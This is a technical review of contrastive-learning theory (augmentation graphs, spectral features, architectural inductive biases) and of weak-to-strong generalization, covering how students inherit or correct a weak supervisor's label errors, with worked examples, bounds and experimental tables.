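Saunshi and colleagues next used SimCLR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 to compare three architectures: ResNet-18, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which cut the picture into patches. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, all three showed much the same relation between contrastive loss and probe accuracy. Removing random crops, and then mirror flips as well, made this relation differ more between architectures.

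The networks differed most when all views of a photograph carried the same code, which no other photograph had. After augmenting a picture, the researchers overwrote 16 of its pixels with this 128-bit code, computed from the original. Views of different photographs could therefore never coincide, and a network could achieve a low loss by using only the code. ViT and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than ResNet-18, but a probe on their features did little better than guessing. ResNet-18 classified the photographs about as well as it had without the codes.

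The researchers also found bad features under SimCLR's full augmentations. They modified ResNet slightly and subtracted each class's average features before computing the loss. The resulting network had a low contrastive loss but poor probe accuracy. This procedure uses the class labels to deliberately make the features worse, so it shows that the architecture can represent bad solutions, but ordinary training evidently avoids them.

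#### News articles

The pattern was similar for text. Saunshi and colleagues trained three small models from scratch on AG News, a collection of short news articles on four topics. One was a bag-of-words model, which averages learned features of individual words and ignores their order. The other two were a recurrent network and a transformer. The bag-of-words model reached a probe accuracy of about 90% under all four augmentations they tried, despite a somewhat higher contrastive loss.

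The other two models' results depended heavily on the augmentation. When a view was an article with 30% of its words removed, the transformer reached a very low loss but failed to classify the topics. Shuffling the remaining words helped but did not close the gap. When a view was the first or second half of an article, both the transformer and the recurrent network failed. Both did well once the full article was also a possible view.

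That last result is hard to explain by overlap. Almost no other article could produce the same full text, so adding it makes shared views rarer. Averaging the features over an article's views gave nearly the same accuracies, which suggests the result didn't come from testing the probe on full articles, which the networks weren't trained on. The effect of the number of features is also puzzling. In the 2021 theorem, extra features can only raise ρ. But when the views were halves of articles, the recurrent network failed with 128 features, while with only two it almost matched the bag of words.

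### What naming one photograph in 5,000 can prove

To check whether standard augmentations are close to disjoint, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 training photographs of one CIFAR-10 class at a time. The network learned to identify which photograph an augmented view came from, and they tested it on new views of the same photographs. Its accuracy, averaged over the ten classes, was above 99.5% in all four augmentation settings, including SimCLR's full set, compared with 0.02% for guessing. They concluded that real augmentations may be closer to disjoint than researchers had thought.

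However, the 5,000 photographs form an empirical graph, and HaoChen and colleagues had already written in 2021 that such a graph would be nearly empty. Their theory concerns the population graph, so the test confirms something both sides expect.

A one-dimensional example shows how different the two graphs can be. Suppose each original is a number between 0 and 1, and augmentation shifts it at random by up to 0.004. If the dataset has 100 originals spaced 0.01 apart, no two share a view, and a classifier can identify the original every time. With 1,000 originals spaced 0.001 apart, a typical view could have come from about eight of them, so even the best classifier is right only about one time in eight. If every number between 0 and 1 is a possible original, the same augmentation produces a connected graph.

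In the population of all possible pictures, τ may well be large, because many pictures could contain exactly the same crop. But such pictures are near-duplicates, and the theory requires chains that lead from one dog to a very different dog without passing through cats. The 5,000-way test doesn't measure whether these chains exist. HaoChen and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2020) as an empirical demonstration of this kind of connection.

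The test rules out one explanation of contrastive learning's success, that labels spread through CIFAR-10 by exact matches between views of training photographs, or at least it shows that such matches are too rare to matter much. Any connection between two training photographs of dogs must involve pictures outside the dataset or the way the network treats similar inputs. This conclusion depends on the augmentation, since the crops kept at least 30% of the picture, while other contrastive learning experiments allow crops as small as 8%.

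The result is harder to reconcile with *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, in which the nodes are the dataset's own images and every class must be connected. It doesn't strictly contradict the theory, because one shared view is enough to link two images, however rarely that view occurs. But links that rare would be almost impossible to find, and the theory's guarantee would hold only if training aligned even the rarest positive pairs.

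The hypercube and the serial numbers are stronger evidence against an explanation based purely on the graph. In both, the population graph is disconnected by construction, so unseen pictures can't provide the missing links. ResNet-18 must have succeeded with the serial numbers for another reason, most likely because its small shared filters make scattered pixels hard to use. The question remains open for unaltered photographs, where all three architectures did about equally well under full augmentation, as they might if the population graph were connected.

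#### Results for data on a connected surface

For some idealised populations, the chains exist and a network can learn from them. Li and Neuman (2025) assumed in *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* that the originals lie on a smooth, connected surface in pixel space and that augmentation adds Gaussian noise. Their graph contains only sampled views, but the weight between two views depends on how likely it is that some point on the surface, sampled or not, produced both. A finite graph can therefore keep links that pass through unseen originals.

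They proved that the graph's eigenvectors approach smooth functions on the surface as the sample grows, provided the distance over which views can link shrinks slowly enough. A network of limited size can approximate smooth functions, so it can also approximate the eigenvectors. At least for this kind of data, a proof now replaces the 2021 assumption that the network can express a minimiser.

The number of views required still rises steeply with the surface's dimension. On a D-dimensional surface, the shortest linking distance the theorem allows is roughly n^(−1/(D+4)), where n is the number of views. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a distance of 0.25 needs about 4,000 views on a two-dimensional surface but 280 trillion on a 20-dimensional one. Li and Neuman also assume that the surface is connected, so their theorem doesn't show whether photographs of dogs lie on a connected surface.

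### Clusters that the network can tell apart

Two of the researchers behind the 2021 theory responded by adding the architecture to it. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, replaced the graph's clusters with what they called minimal implementable clusters. The idea is that a cluster may contain many disconnected pieces, as long as the network can't separate them. They require a division of all views into m clusters with the following properties:

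- At most a small share α of positive pairs contain views from two different clusters.
- The network can compute which cluster a view belongs to, giving 1 for that cluster and 0 for the others.
- No function g that the network and a linear probe can compute splits a cluster cleanly. Within each cluster, the average of (g(x) − g(x⁺))² over positive pairs must be at least β times the average of (g(x) − g(x′))² over random pairs.

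If g took one value on half of a cluster and another on the rest, and no positive pair joined the halves, the first average would be 0 and the last condition would fail. A split that the network can't compute therefore doesn't violate the condition.

Suppose that all views in a cluster have the same label and the network has exactly k = m features. Choose the network that minimises the version of the spectral loss with the penalty σ on correlated features, where σ is greater than α/P_min. Then some linear probe satisfies

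average squared error ≤ (α/β) · P_max / (P_min − α),

where P_max and P_min are the shares of views in the largest and smallest clusters. With ten equal clusters, α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 0.01. A wrong prediction means a squared error of at least 1/2, so the probe misclassifies at most about 2% of views. As in the 2021 theorem, the bound compares links between clusters with connections inside them, but β now counts only the divisions that the architecture allows.

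#### Four corners of a square

This theorem still requires more features than some networks need. Suppose four disconnected clusters lie at the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). An unrestricted network with two features (k = 2) can minimise the loss with any two uncorrelated patterns over the corners, including one that pairs opposite corners. A linear network can compute only weighted sums of the two coordinates, so its two features must separate left from right and top from bottom. The first theorem requires four features, one per corner, but these two are enough to classify the clusters as left or right, or as top or bottom.

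HaoChen and Ma cover such cases with a theorem about eigenfunctions, which are eigenvectors for graphs that may have infinitely many nodes. The theorem assumes that the network can compute m uncorrelated functions that hardly change between the two views of a positive pair. It also assumes that any other such function the network can compute is close to a combination of these m, and that a probe can predict the labels from them. Training with k = m features then gives a small error. They note that the proof is almost trivial when the functions don't change at all, so the main contribution is stating the right conditions.

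The theorem greatly reduces the number of features needed in a slightly different version of the hypercube, where augmentation multiplies each irrelevant coordinate by its own factor between 1/2 and 1. Suppose there are d coordinates and augmentation leaves s of them unchanged. If the label depends on one of those s coordinates, a linear network with s features allows a probe with no error. For an unrestricted network with up to 2^(d−1) features, some minimiser of the loss is useless to every linear probe. With d = 50 and s = 10, the linear network needs 10 features, while an unrestricted one needs more than 560 trillion to exclude such minimisers. The theorem based on clusters gives an intermediate figure of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

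Other architectures reduce the number of features needed by different amounts. A one-layer network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, needs 2^s features, but the label can depend on the s informative coordinates in any way. If those coordinates form a short patch that can appear anywhere in the input, a convolutional network also needs 2^s features, while an ordinary ReLU network needs at least d × 2^(s−1).

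The example closest to ordinary photographs limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input. Suppose each class consists of many disconnected pieces packed closely into a group. A network this smooth can't give neighbouring pieces very different features, so it treats each group as a single cluster. But with ten groups and ten classes, the published bound falls below 1 only if the groups are at least 63 times as far apart as they are wide.

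#### A test on CIFAR-10

HaoChen and Ma also tried to count the clusters that real networks can separate. They took a network pretrained with the spectral loss and trained it further to produce m features that differ as little as possible between two views of the same photograph. They then rescaled the features to be uncorrelated and equally large, and measured the average squared distance between two views of the same test photograph. The result would be 0 if both views always had the same features and 2 if the views were unrelated.

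| Features (m) | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | ResNet-101 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.138 | 0.163 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.340 | 0.459 | 0.389 |

They conclude that these networks can divide the photographs fairly cleanly into ten clusters but not into 100 or 300, though the sharp rise comes only after 100.

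We can't tell from the rise alone whether the limit comes from the network or the graph. For an unrestricted network, the lowest possible value is twice the average of the first m Laplacian eigenvalues, which never falls as m grows. A population graph with a few dozen well-connected clusters would produce a similar rise for any architecture. If different images had no views in common, an unrestricted network would score 0 even at m = 300, and the whole 0.521 would come from ResNet-18 and its training. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how connected the population graph is, which is the original question.

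The differences between networks are easier to interpret because all four networks used the same photographs. The gap between 0.521 for ResNet-18 and 0.340 for Wide ResNet must therefore come from the architecture or the training. Part of it may come from training, since each figure is the best of nine runs and not a proven minimum.

HaoChen and Ma acknowledge other limits of the theory. It requires exactly as many features as there are suitable functions. With more features, the network may learn unhelpful ones and leave out useful ones. The theory also doesn't account for the training algorithm, so it can't explain why weight decay made such a difference on the hypercube.

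#### A bound without the network

In *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee that holds for any network, whatever its size or architecture. The guarantee depends on how well the trained features capture the graph's leading eigenvectors and on a number called the augmentation complexity, which is smaller for stronger augmentations.

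This is consistent with the lemma about shuffled features. For n equally likely originals with disjoint views, the squared augmentation complexity is n, so the guarantee is weakest where the lemma applies. The measure of feature quality also doesn't capture what helped ResNet-18 with the serial numbers. ViT's features were more consistent between views of the same photograph, so they would probably score better even though they were useless for classification.

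### Labels that spread without a path

If the architecture limits which clusters a network can separate, a label can reach inputs that no chain of views connects to it. In the square, suppose only the two upper corners have labels, with "dog" at (1, 1) and "cat" at (−1, 1). No augmentation leads from the upper corners to the lower ones. A linear network still learns the two coordinates as its features. The labelled corners differ only in the first coordinate, so a probe with a small penalty on large weights uses only that coordinate and labels the lower right corner "dog" and the lower left corner "cat".

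With the same data, augmentation and labels, an unrestricted network with k = 4 can give each corner its own feature. The same probe then gives both lower corners a score of 0, as it would for the isolated group of Bulldogs in the earlier example.

The links that a network supplies can also be wrong. If the lower right corner contains cats and the lower left one dogs, the linear network gets every lower view wrong, much as the probe failed on the four-node graph when sketches had stronger links to the wrong photographs. A different augmentation could correct this for an unrestricted network with two features. If the augmentation often turned views at (1, 1) into views at (−1, −1), and those at (−1, 1) into views at (1, −1), the network would group the opposite corners and classify all four correctly. The linear network would still fail, because no weighted sum of the coordinates separates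 the two diagonals.

Links can also come from sources other than the augmentations and the architecture. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) treats overlap within each class as a very strong assumption and relaxes it by adding a measure of similarity between the original images. This measure links members of a class that augmentation leaves unconnected. It can come from a generative model or from auxiliary information about the images.

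Where a label spreads therefore depends on the data, the augmentation and the network together. Estimates of link strength already partly reflect all three, because researchers derive them from a trained network's errors. On the hypercube, a network that could detect the signs would give an estimate of no links between originals that differ only in their last 40 numbers, while a network restricted to the first ten numbers would be unable to tell those originals apart.

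## What happens to a weak supervisor's mistakes and gaps?

The theorems about transfer between domains assume that every source label is correct, but a weak supervisor gets some labels wrong and leaves others out. If the student is a linear probe on spectral features, the damage depends more on whether the wrong labels cover a whole cluster of the graph than on how many there are.

### Which errors reach the student's predictions

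Shen and colleagues proved a closed formula for the scores that a probe gives to target inputs. Take the graph's matrix, keep only its k leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and call the result G. Write G_SS for the part of G that links source inputs to one another and G_TS for the part that links target inputs to source inputs. If all inputs are equally common and y lists the source labels, then

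target scores = G_TS (G_SS + μI)⁻¹ y,

where μ grows in proportion to the penalty on the probe's weights.

Shen and colleagues used the formula only with correct labels, but because it is linear in y, we can also derive the effect of mistakes. If the weak labels are y = t + e, where t holds the true labels and e the errors, the target scores are the scores that correct labels would have produced plus G_TS (G_SS + μI)⁻¹ e.

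With n labelled inputs, e is a list of n numbers. The probe uses only k features, and any part of e orthogonal to all of them does not affect any score. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, only about k/n of their squared size lies along the features. For 1,000 labels and five features, that is 0.5%. The penalty further shrinks the part along the features, especially in directions with small eigenvalues.

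#### The same error rate with two outcomes

Suppose a collection contains sketches and photos of three breeds of dog (Brittanys, Bulldogs and Beagles) and two of cat (Persians and Tabbies), with equally many pictures of each kind. A supervisor labels the sketches, using +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A random walk stays within one breed, and each step moves to a random picture in the same style with probability 0.98 or in the other style with probability 0.02. The five largest eigenvalues, one for each breed, are all 1, and the next is 0.96. With k = 5 and a very small penalty, a photo's score is the average label on the sketches of its breed.

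If the supervisor flips a random 20% of the labels, the average for each breed of dog falls from 1 to 0.6, and the average for each breed of cat rises from −1 to −0.6. The signs stay the same, so every photo still gets the right label. With 100 sketches of each breed, chance typically moves these averages by about 0.08, so they are very unlikely to change sign.

Now suppose the wrong 20% are the Bulldog sketches, all labelled "cat". The average label for Bulldogs is −1, so the student calls every Bulldog photo a cat. The supervisor is 80% accurate in both cases, but the student's accuracy on the photos is 100% in the first case and 80% in the second.

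Gaps follow the same formula, with the unlabelled sketches counted as part of the target. The table gives the score of a Bulldog photo for each kind of mistake or gap. The last column is for a graph that also links breeds of the same class, and a network with only two features, one for dogs and one for cats.

| What happens to 20% of the sketches | Five features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sketches get the wrong label | 0.6 | 0.6 |
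| All Bulldogs get the wrong label | −1 | 0.33 |
| Random sketches get no label | 1 | 1 |
| All Bulldogs get no label | 0 | 1 |

With two features, the student averages over all the dogs, so the correct labels on Brittanys and Beagles outweigh the wrong ones on Bulldogs. Using fewer features therefore corrects more mistakes, but if the task really did put Bulldogs in a different class from other dogs, the student with two features would get them wrong even with perfect labels.

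With five features, leaving the Bulldogs unlabelled is less harmful than mislabelling them, because a score of 0 shows that the student has no evidence, while a wrong score of −1 looks just like a confident correct answer.

#### The general rule for linear students

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a similar decomposition for any student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. In the simplest case, the student's features define a set of functions it can represent, and training finds the closest one to the weak labels. Then

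student's squared error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's squared error that the features can represent.

In one example, two supervisors each have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one and 6 with the other. These figures fit a supervisor error made of two parts, with squared sizes of 4 and 1, and a student that would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if its features can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the supervisor's, if they can represent only the larger part.

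Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a supervisor, because a student may learn better from a supervisor with large errors that the student can't represent than from one with small errors that it can represent.

### Random label noise

In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) use the augmentation graph to analyze scattered label errors. They assume that edge weights are nearly equal within a cluster and much smaller between clusters. The matrix of learned features then has one large singular value for each cluster, and the rest are close to zero. A linear classifier with a suitable penalty can fit the average label of each cluster but can barely fit the differences between individual labels.

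For Gaussian noise, the main contribution to the error is the noise variance times the number of clusters, divided by the number of labels. This is the k/n factor from the derivation above, with one feature per cluster. With ten clusters and 50,000 labels, 1/5,000 of the noise variance remains.

They also prove how many flipped labels the classifier can tolerate. Ignoring small corrections, it labels every training example correctly if

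share of wrong labels < 1 / (1 + C × largest cluster size / smallest cluster size),

where C is the largest share of any cluster's wrong labels that go to a single class. With ten classes, equal clusters and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, C is 1/9 and the limit is 90%. If all the errors in some cluster go to one wrong class, C is 1 and the limit is 50%. For equal clusters, the limit is just the point at which the right label stops being the most common one in its cluster.

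The flips must affect every cluster at about the same rate. The mislabelled Bulldogs make up 20% of the labels, well below either limit, but the classifier would still get all of them wrong.

#### Experiments on CIFAR and WebVision

To test whether pretraining helps in practice, Xue and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-32 with SimCLR and then fine-tuned the whole network on noisy labels. They combined pretraining with existing methods for noisy labels, including mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, and ELR, which encourages the network to stay close to its earlier predictions. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the last column, the wrong label depends on the true class.

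| Training method | 20% random | 50% random | 80% random | 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 89.7 | 84.5 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Pretraining and mixup | 90.8 | 84.6 | 74.8 | 87.5 |
| ELR | 90.6 | 87.7 | 69.5 | 86.6 |
| Pretraining and ELR | 91.3 | 89.1 | 77.7 | 89.7 |
| Pretraining alone | 88.8 | 82.8 | 72.0 | 83.5 |

Pretraining matters most when 80% of the labels are wrong. The right label is still the most common one, at 20% compared with about 9% for each wrong label, so a classifier that averages over clusters can recover it. Class-dependent noise lowers accuracy more than the same amount of random noise. With pretraining alone, accuracy is about the same under 40% class-dependent noise as under 50% random noise, except on CIFAR-100, where it is lower (52.4% compared with 56.1%).

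The theorem covers a linear classifier, which can't memorise individual labels. A fully fine-tuned network can eventually memorise them, including the wrong ones, but Xue and colleagues found that pretraining delays this by shrinking the smaller singular values of the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its outputs respond to changes in its weights.

The experiments also used 66,000 pictures from WebVision, where labels come from web searches instead of artificial flips. Pretraining raised accuracy from 71.4% to 76.3% with mixup and from 76.3% to 79.5% with ELR. These gains are much smaller than those under 80% random noise, but they show that pretraining can also help with real labeling errors.

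### Mistakes that depend on the input

A weak supervisor's errors are usually systematic. Lang and colleagues point out that a rule or a small model gives a fixed answer to each input, so the wrong labels come from the supervisor's limitations. They consider standard theories of noisy labels a poor fit for such errors. Systematic errors are also more likely to fill a cluster, because a supervisor that misjudges one review may well misjudge similar ones.

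Their theory replaces the spectral features with two assumptions, one about the student and one about the data. As in the theory of Cai and colleagues, the student must be robust, meaning that it gives an input and its neighbours the same label. For a review, the neighbours might be all its fluent paraphrases. The data must satisfy an expansion condition. For two sets A and B, any part of B that makes up more than a share q of B must have neighbours in A, and those neighbours' share of A must be more than c times the part's share of B. The condition only has to hold for parts that could be the mistakes or the correct answers of some student of the chosen type.

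#### How expansion limits errors on unlabelled inputs

The argument for coverage expansion applies to each class separately. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a fraction *a* < 1/2 of the inputs it covers, and a robust student is wrong on a fraction *u* of the inputs the supervisor left unlabelled.

- The unlabelled inputs that the student gets wrong have neighbours among at least c × u of the correctly labelled inputs. The student is also wrong on these neighbours, so it disagrees with their weak labels.
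- The unlabelled inputs that the student gets right have neighbours among at least c × (1 − u) of the mislabelled inputs. The student is also right on these neighbours, so again it disagrees with their weak labels.

On the covered inputs, the student therefore disagrees with the supervisor at a rate of at least c × [(1 − a)u + a(1 − u)]. Rearranging gives

u ≤ (disagreement − c × a) / (c × (1 − 2a)).

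If 10% of the weak labels are wrong, c is 0.8, and the student disagrees with 12% of the weak labels, then the student is wrong on at most about 6% of the unlabelled inputs. The full theorem replaces this figure with q if q is larger, and adds a term for inputs on which the student isn't robust.

Pseudolabel correction works in a similar way. For two classes, the student's true error on the covered inputs is

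disagreement + a × (1 − 2z),

where z is the share of the mislabelled inputs that the student gets right. If the correctly labelled inputs have many mislabelled neighbours, a robust student that is right on the former must also be right on many of the latter, so z can't be small.

#### The test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues checked these conditions on the film reviews from the start of the report, with "incredible" and "horrible" as the supervisor's only clues. They generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model. To turn a labelled review into an unlabelled one, they prevented the model from using either word. To turn a mislabelled review into a correctly labelled one, they had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence to include the right word.

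Finding the lowest c over all possible students is computationally intractable, so the reported c is the lowest value found among students trained on many different samples. The true minimum could be lower. In the table, c measures expansion between correctly labelled and mislabelled reviews, and the student's errors are the worst from five training runs.

| Measurement | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
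|---|---|---|
| Wrong weak labels | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with weak labels | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on error, labelled reviews | 5% | 37% |
| Actual error, labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on error, unlabelled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Actual error, unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones. The bounds correctly distinguish the two cases, which few theories of this subject have been shown to do on real data. However, the evidence is only these two cases, both from one dataset and one pair of words. The published bounds also match what the formulas give for a student perfectly robust to paraphrasing, and any lack of robustness would raise them.

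The choice of student matters too. A student that only counts words could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" an equally large negative weight and every other word a weight of zero. It would then correct none of the supervisor's mistakes and have no basis for classifying the reviews the supervisor left unlabelled.

#### Neighbours compared with eigenvectors

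The theory of Lang and colleagues also does not guarantee that the mislabelled Bulldogs will be corrected. In the graph with five separate breeds, no Bulldog sketch has a correctly labelled neighbour, so c is 0.

The expansion bound and spectral features differ over longer paths. In the ring of eight inputs, the opposite pair has no direct neighbour with a label, so the expansion bound does not cover it, but spectral features still spread the right labels to it through the inputs in between. A wider neighbourhood would include the opposite pair, but the student would then have to give the same label to everything in that neighbourhood.

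In return, Lang and colleagues assume much less about the student. It can be any classifier trained by any method, so it need not minimise a contrastive loss or have a limited number of features. One version of their theorems also relaxes the robustness requirement, so the student may classify a few of each input's neighbours differently from the input itself. That version uses a weighted graph much like the augmentation graph and requires a set to still have many neighbours after losing a small share of its edge weight.

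Contrastive pretraining may be one way to get the robustness they assume. If a feature has an average square of 1 and an eigenvalue of 0.99, its average squared change between two views of an original is only 0.02. A probe that puts moderate weights on such features will rarely change its answer from one view to the next.

### Inputs with both easy and hard patterns

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) traces expansion between labelled and unlabelled inputs to inputs that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. For example, a review might call a film "incredible" and also praise it more subtly. The weak supervisor can use only the easy pattern, while the student can also use the hard one. The supervisor labels these overlapping inputs mostly correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn from those labels what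 the hard pattern means. The student can then classify inputs that have only the hard pattern, where the supervisor's labels are unreliable.

This held in a simulation with 100 easy inputs, 100 hard ones and a growing number of overlapping ones. Most of the student's gain over the supervisor came on the hard inputs. With few overlapping inputs, the student did worse than its supervisor on the easy inputs because it also learned from the wrong labels on the hard ones.

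In real data, nobody knows which inputs overlap. Shin and colleagues treat an input as hard if the supervisor has low confidence in its label. Among the rest, they count an input as overlapping if its features are similar to those of some hard input. They then trained students on sets with different shares of overlapping inputs, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise linear probes on the much larger Llama3 8B. Over 19 datasets, students generally did better as the share rose, although the results fell into three groups:

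- With too few overlapping inputs, or too many errors in detecting them, the student did worse than the supervisor.
- With a moderate number, it did about as well or slightly better.
- With many, it came close to a student trained on correct labels.

The experiment supports their account, but the result has another possible explanation. Raising the share of overlapping inputs also removes the inputs on which the supervisor had low confidence, so the student may improve partly because it gets fewer wrong labels.

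### The student's features as a filter

More recent theories explain the gain by comparing the two models' features. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) study a weak model trained on true labels and a student trained on the weak model's predictions. Each model is a linear function of fixed features, which they separate into a main part that a sample represents reliably and a remainder that acts like noise.

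Let P_w be the matrix that turns a list of labels into the nearest one the weak model can express with its main features, allowing for its penalty on large weights. Let P_s be the same for the student. If y now lists the true labels, (I − P_w)y is what the weak model gets wrong. Their main theorem says that

gap to a student with correct labels ≈ the average squared entry of P_s(I − P_w)y.

The student copies a mistake only if its own main features can represent it. P_s has the same form as G_SS(G_SS + μI)⁻¹, the factor that gives a spectral probe's scores on its own source inputs. P_s is therefore the same kind of filter, but its features can come from any kind of pretraining.

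#### A student that fits every wrong label

In the example, the true label is a random number with variance 1. The weak model's main feature mixes the label with independent noise, and the label accounts for 60% of the feature's variance. The best prediction from this feature has a mean squared error of 0.4. Of this, 0.16 comes from predicting values that are too close to zero and 0.24 from the noise.

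The student's main feature is the label itself, which can represent the shrinkage but not the noise. The student's error on new inputs is 0.16, even though it fits the weak labels and their noise almost perfectly on the training set. It achieves this fit with a very large number of minor features, which have almost no effect on new inputs.

Xue and colleagues argue that Lang and colleagues' theory, by contrast, explains correction only by the student's failure to fit the wrong labels. The criticism is fair for the training set. But Lang and colleagues' bounds use disagreement over the whole population, and this student does disagree with its supervisor on new inputs, by an average squared distance of 0.24.

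#### Predicting the student's error without labels

The largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of labels depends only on the two models' features. In 2025, Xue and colleagues tested whether this number predicts which supervisors produce better students.

| Task | Student | Supervisors | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear layer |
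| Two sets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Linear layer |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole network |

The number had a strong rank correlation with the student's error in all three experiments, including the one that fine-tuned the whole network. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, it still tracked the student's error, while the size of the supervisor, measured by the dimension of its activations, was a poor guide. However, computing the number requires choosing which features count as main and how strong to make the penalty. The number is useful without labels only if people can also choose these two settings without labels.

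Without true labels, no procedure can determine in every case whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors and student predictions but different true labels. The student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's in one situation (4.25 versus 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 versus 11.25).

Knowing how the supervisors learned reduces this uncertainty. The measure of Xue and colleagues relies on such knowledge, since it assumes that the weak model fitted true labels with known features. A few correct labels can remove the remaining uncertainty. The number of labels needed to choose each supervisor's weight depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved. The number of such differences is always smaller than the number of supervisors, however many features the student has.

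#### Early stopping and limited width

A student can filter out errors even if its features are no better than its supervisor's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* groups existing theories by whether the student has more capacity, has a stronger penalty or stops training earlier. In the paper's own model, two resources limit the student, one of them the width of its network, and the scarcer one determines how much of the supervisor's error passes to the student.

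*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes a filter similar to the spectral one. The student copies the supervisor's components up to the degree of the true function, while the student's higher-degree components stay close to their starting values.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a linear convolutional network supervising a non-linear one, the student. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the benefit. With little data, the student overfits, and the amount of data determines whether the overfitting is harmless.

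### How much pretraining does the student need?

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again treats pretraining as a search for leading eigenvectors. In the paper's model, inputs vary more in one direction than in any other, and pretraining finds this direction from unlabelled data. The true label depends in a complicated way on a direction that may differ from this one. The student starts from the pretrained direction and trains on labels from a supervisor whose direction is somewhat wrong.

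From a random start in a high-dimensional space, the student makes almost no progress even with correct labels, because the noise in each training step outweighs the signal. If the pretrained direction is close enough to the true one, the student improves and then levels off at an error that depends on the supervisor's bias. The proof guarantees this only for starting points within a certain angle of the true direction, and that limit ranges from 0.6° to 6.1° depending on the network's activation function. In simulations, the same thing happened from as far away as about 50°. Very long training slowly raised the error back towards the supervisor's level.

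The model explicitly requires the dominant pattern in the unlabelled data to be relevant to the task, a condition that also applies to the augmentation graph. Better pretraining on a strong but irrelevant pattern wouldn't help.

Yao and colleagues then tested 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they froze the network and trained a linear layer to predict which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a 1-billion-parameter model. Over roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student was no more accurate than its supervisor. Its accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and levelled off.

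The student's accuracy closely followed that of linear probes on the same checkpoints, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. This is partly to be expected, because the student is itself a linear probe on those features, trained on weaker labels. The checkpoints show that a student needs good features before it can outperform its supervisor. To learn which of the supervisor's mistakes the student corrects, researchers would also have to compare those mistakes with the structure of the student's features.

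## Does the graph account carry over to pretrained language models?

The theorems about link strength cover networks trained on pairs of views, but Pythia and most other language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To apply the theorems to these models, we need to know which texts count as a positive pair and whether next-token prediction recovers the leading eigenvectors of the resulting graph.

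### Positive pairs made of text

The 2022 theorems of HaoChen and colleagues apply to any symmetrical way of drawing pairs, so they don't require images. The closest match in language is SimCSE, a contrastive method that Gao and colleagues published in 2021. It runs the same sentence through a network twice and treats the two encodings as a positive pair. The encodings differ only because the network switches off a random selection of its units each time. Since the sentence never changes, every sentence in the graph links only to itself. Any similarity between different sentences has to come from the network, as it did on the hypercube.

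Next-token prediction gives a richer graph. Two prefixes (the text so far) are linked if the same token can follow both, and we can draw a positive pair by picking a token and then independently picking two prefixes that precede it. Masked models such as BERT hide some tokens and predict them from the rest. In their graph, two partly hidden texts are linked if the same token can fill a gap in both.

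A small example has four equally common prefixes: "I recommend this film for its", "I disliked this film for its", and the same two with "car" in place of "film". The table gives the probability of each next token.

| Prefix | superb | dreadful | unpredictable | predictable | acting | engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, praise | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Film, complaint | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
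| Car, praise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Car, complaint | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

One step of the random walk goes from a prefix to a next token and back to a prefix that could have preceded it. A walk that starts at praise for a film returns there with probability 0.5, and reaches the complaint about a film with probability 0.3, praise for a car with 0.15 and the complaint about a car with 0.05. This is the same four-node graph as for sketches and photos, with film and car as the domains. The eigenvalues are 1 for the constant pattern, 0.6 for the domain, 0.3 for the class and 0.1 for the mixed pattern.

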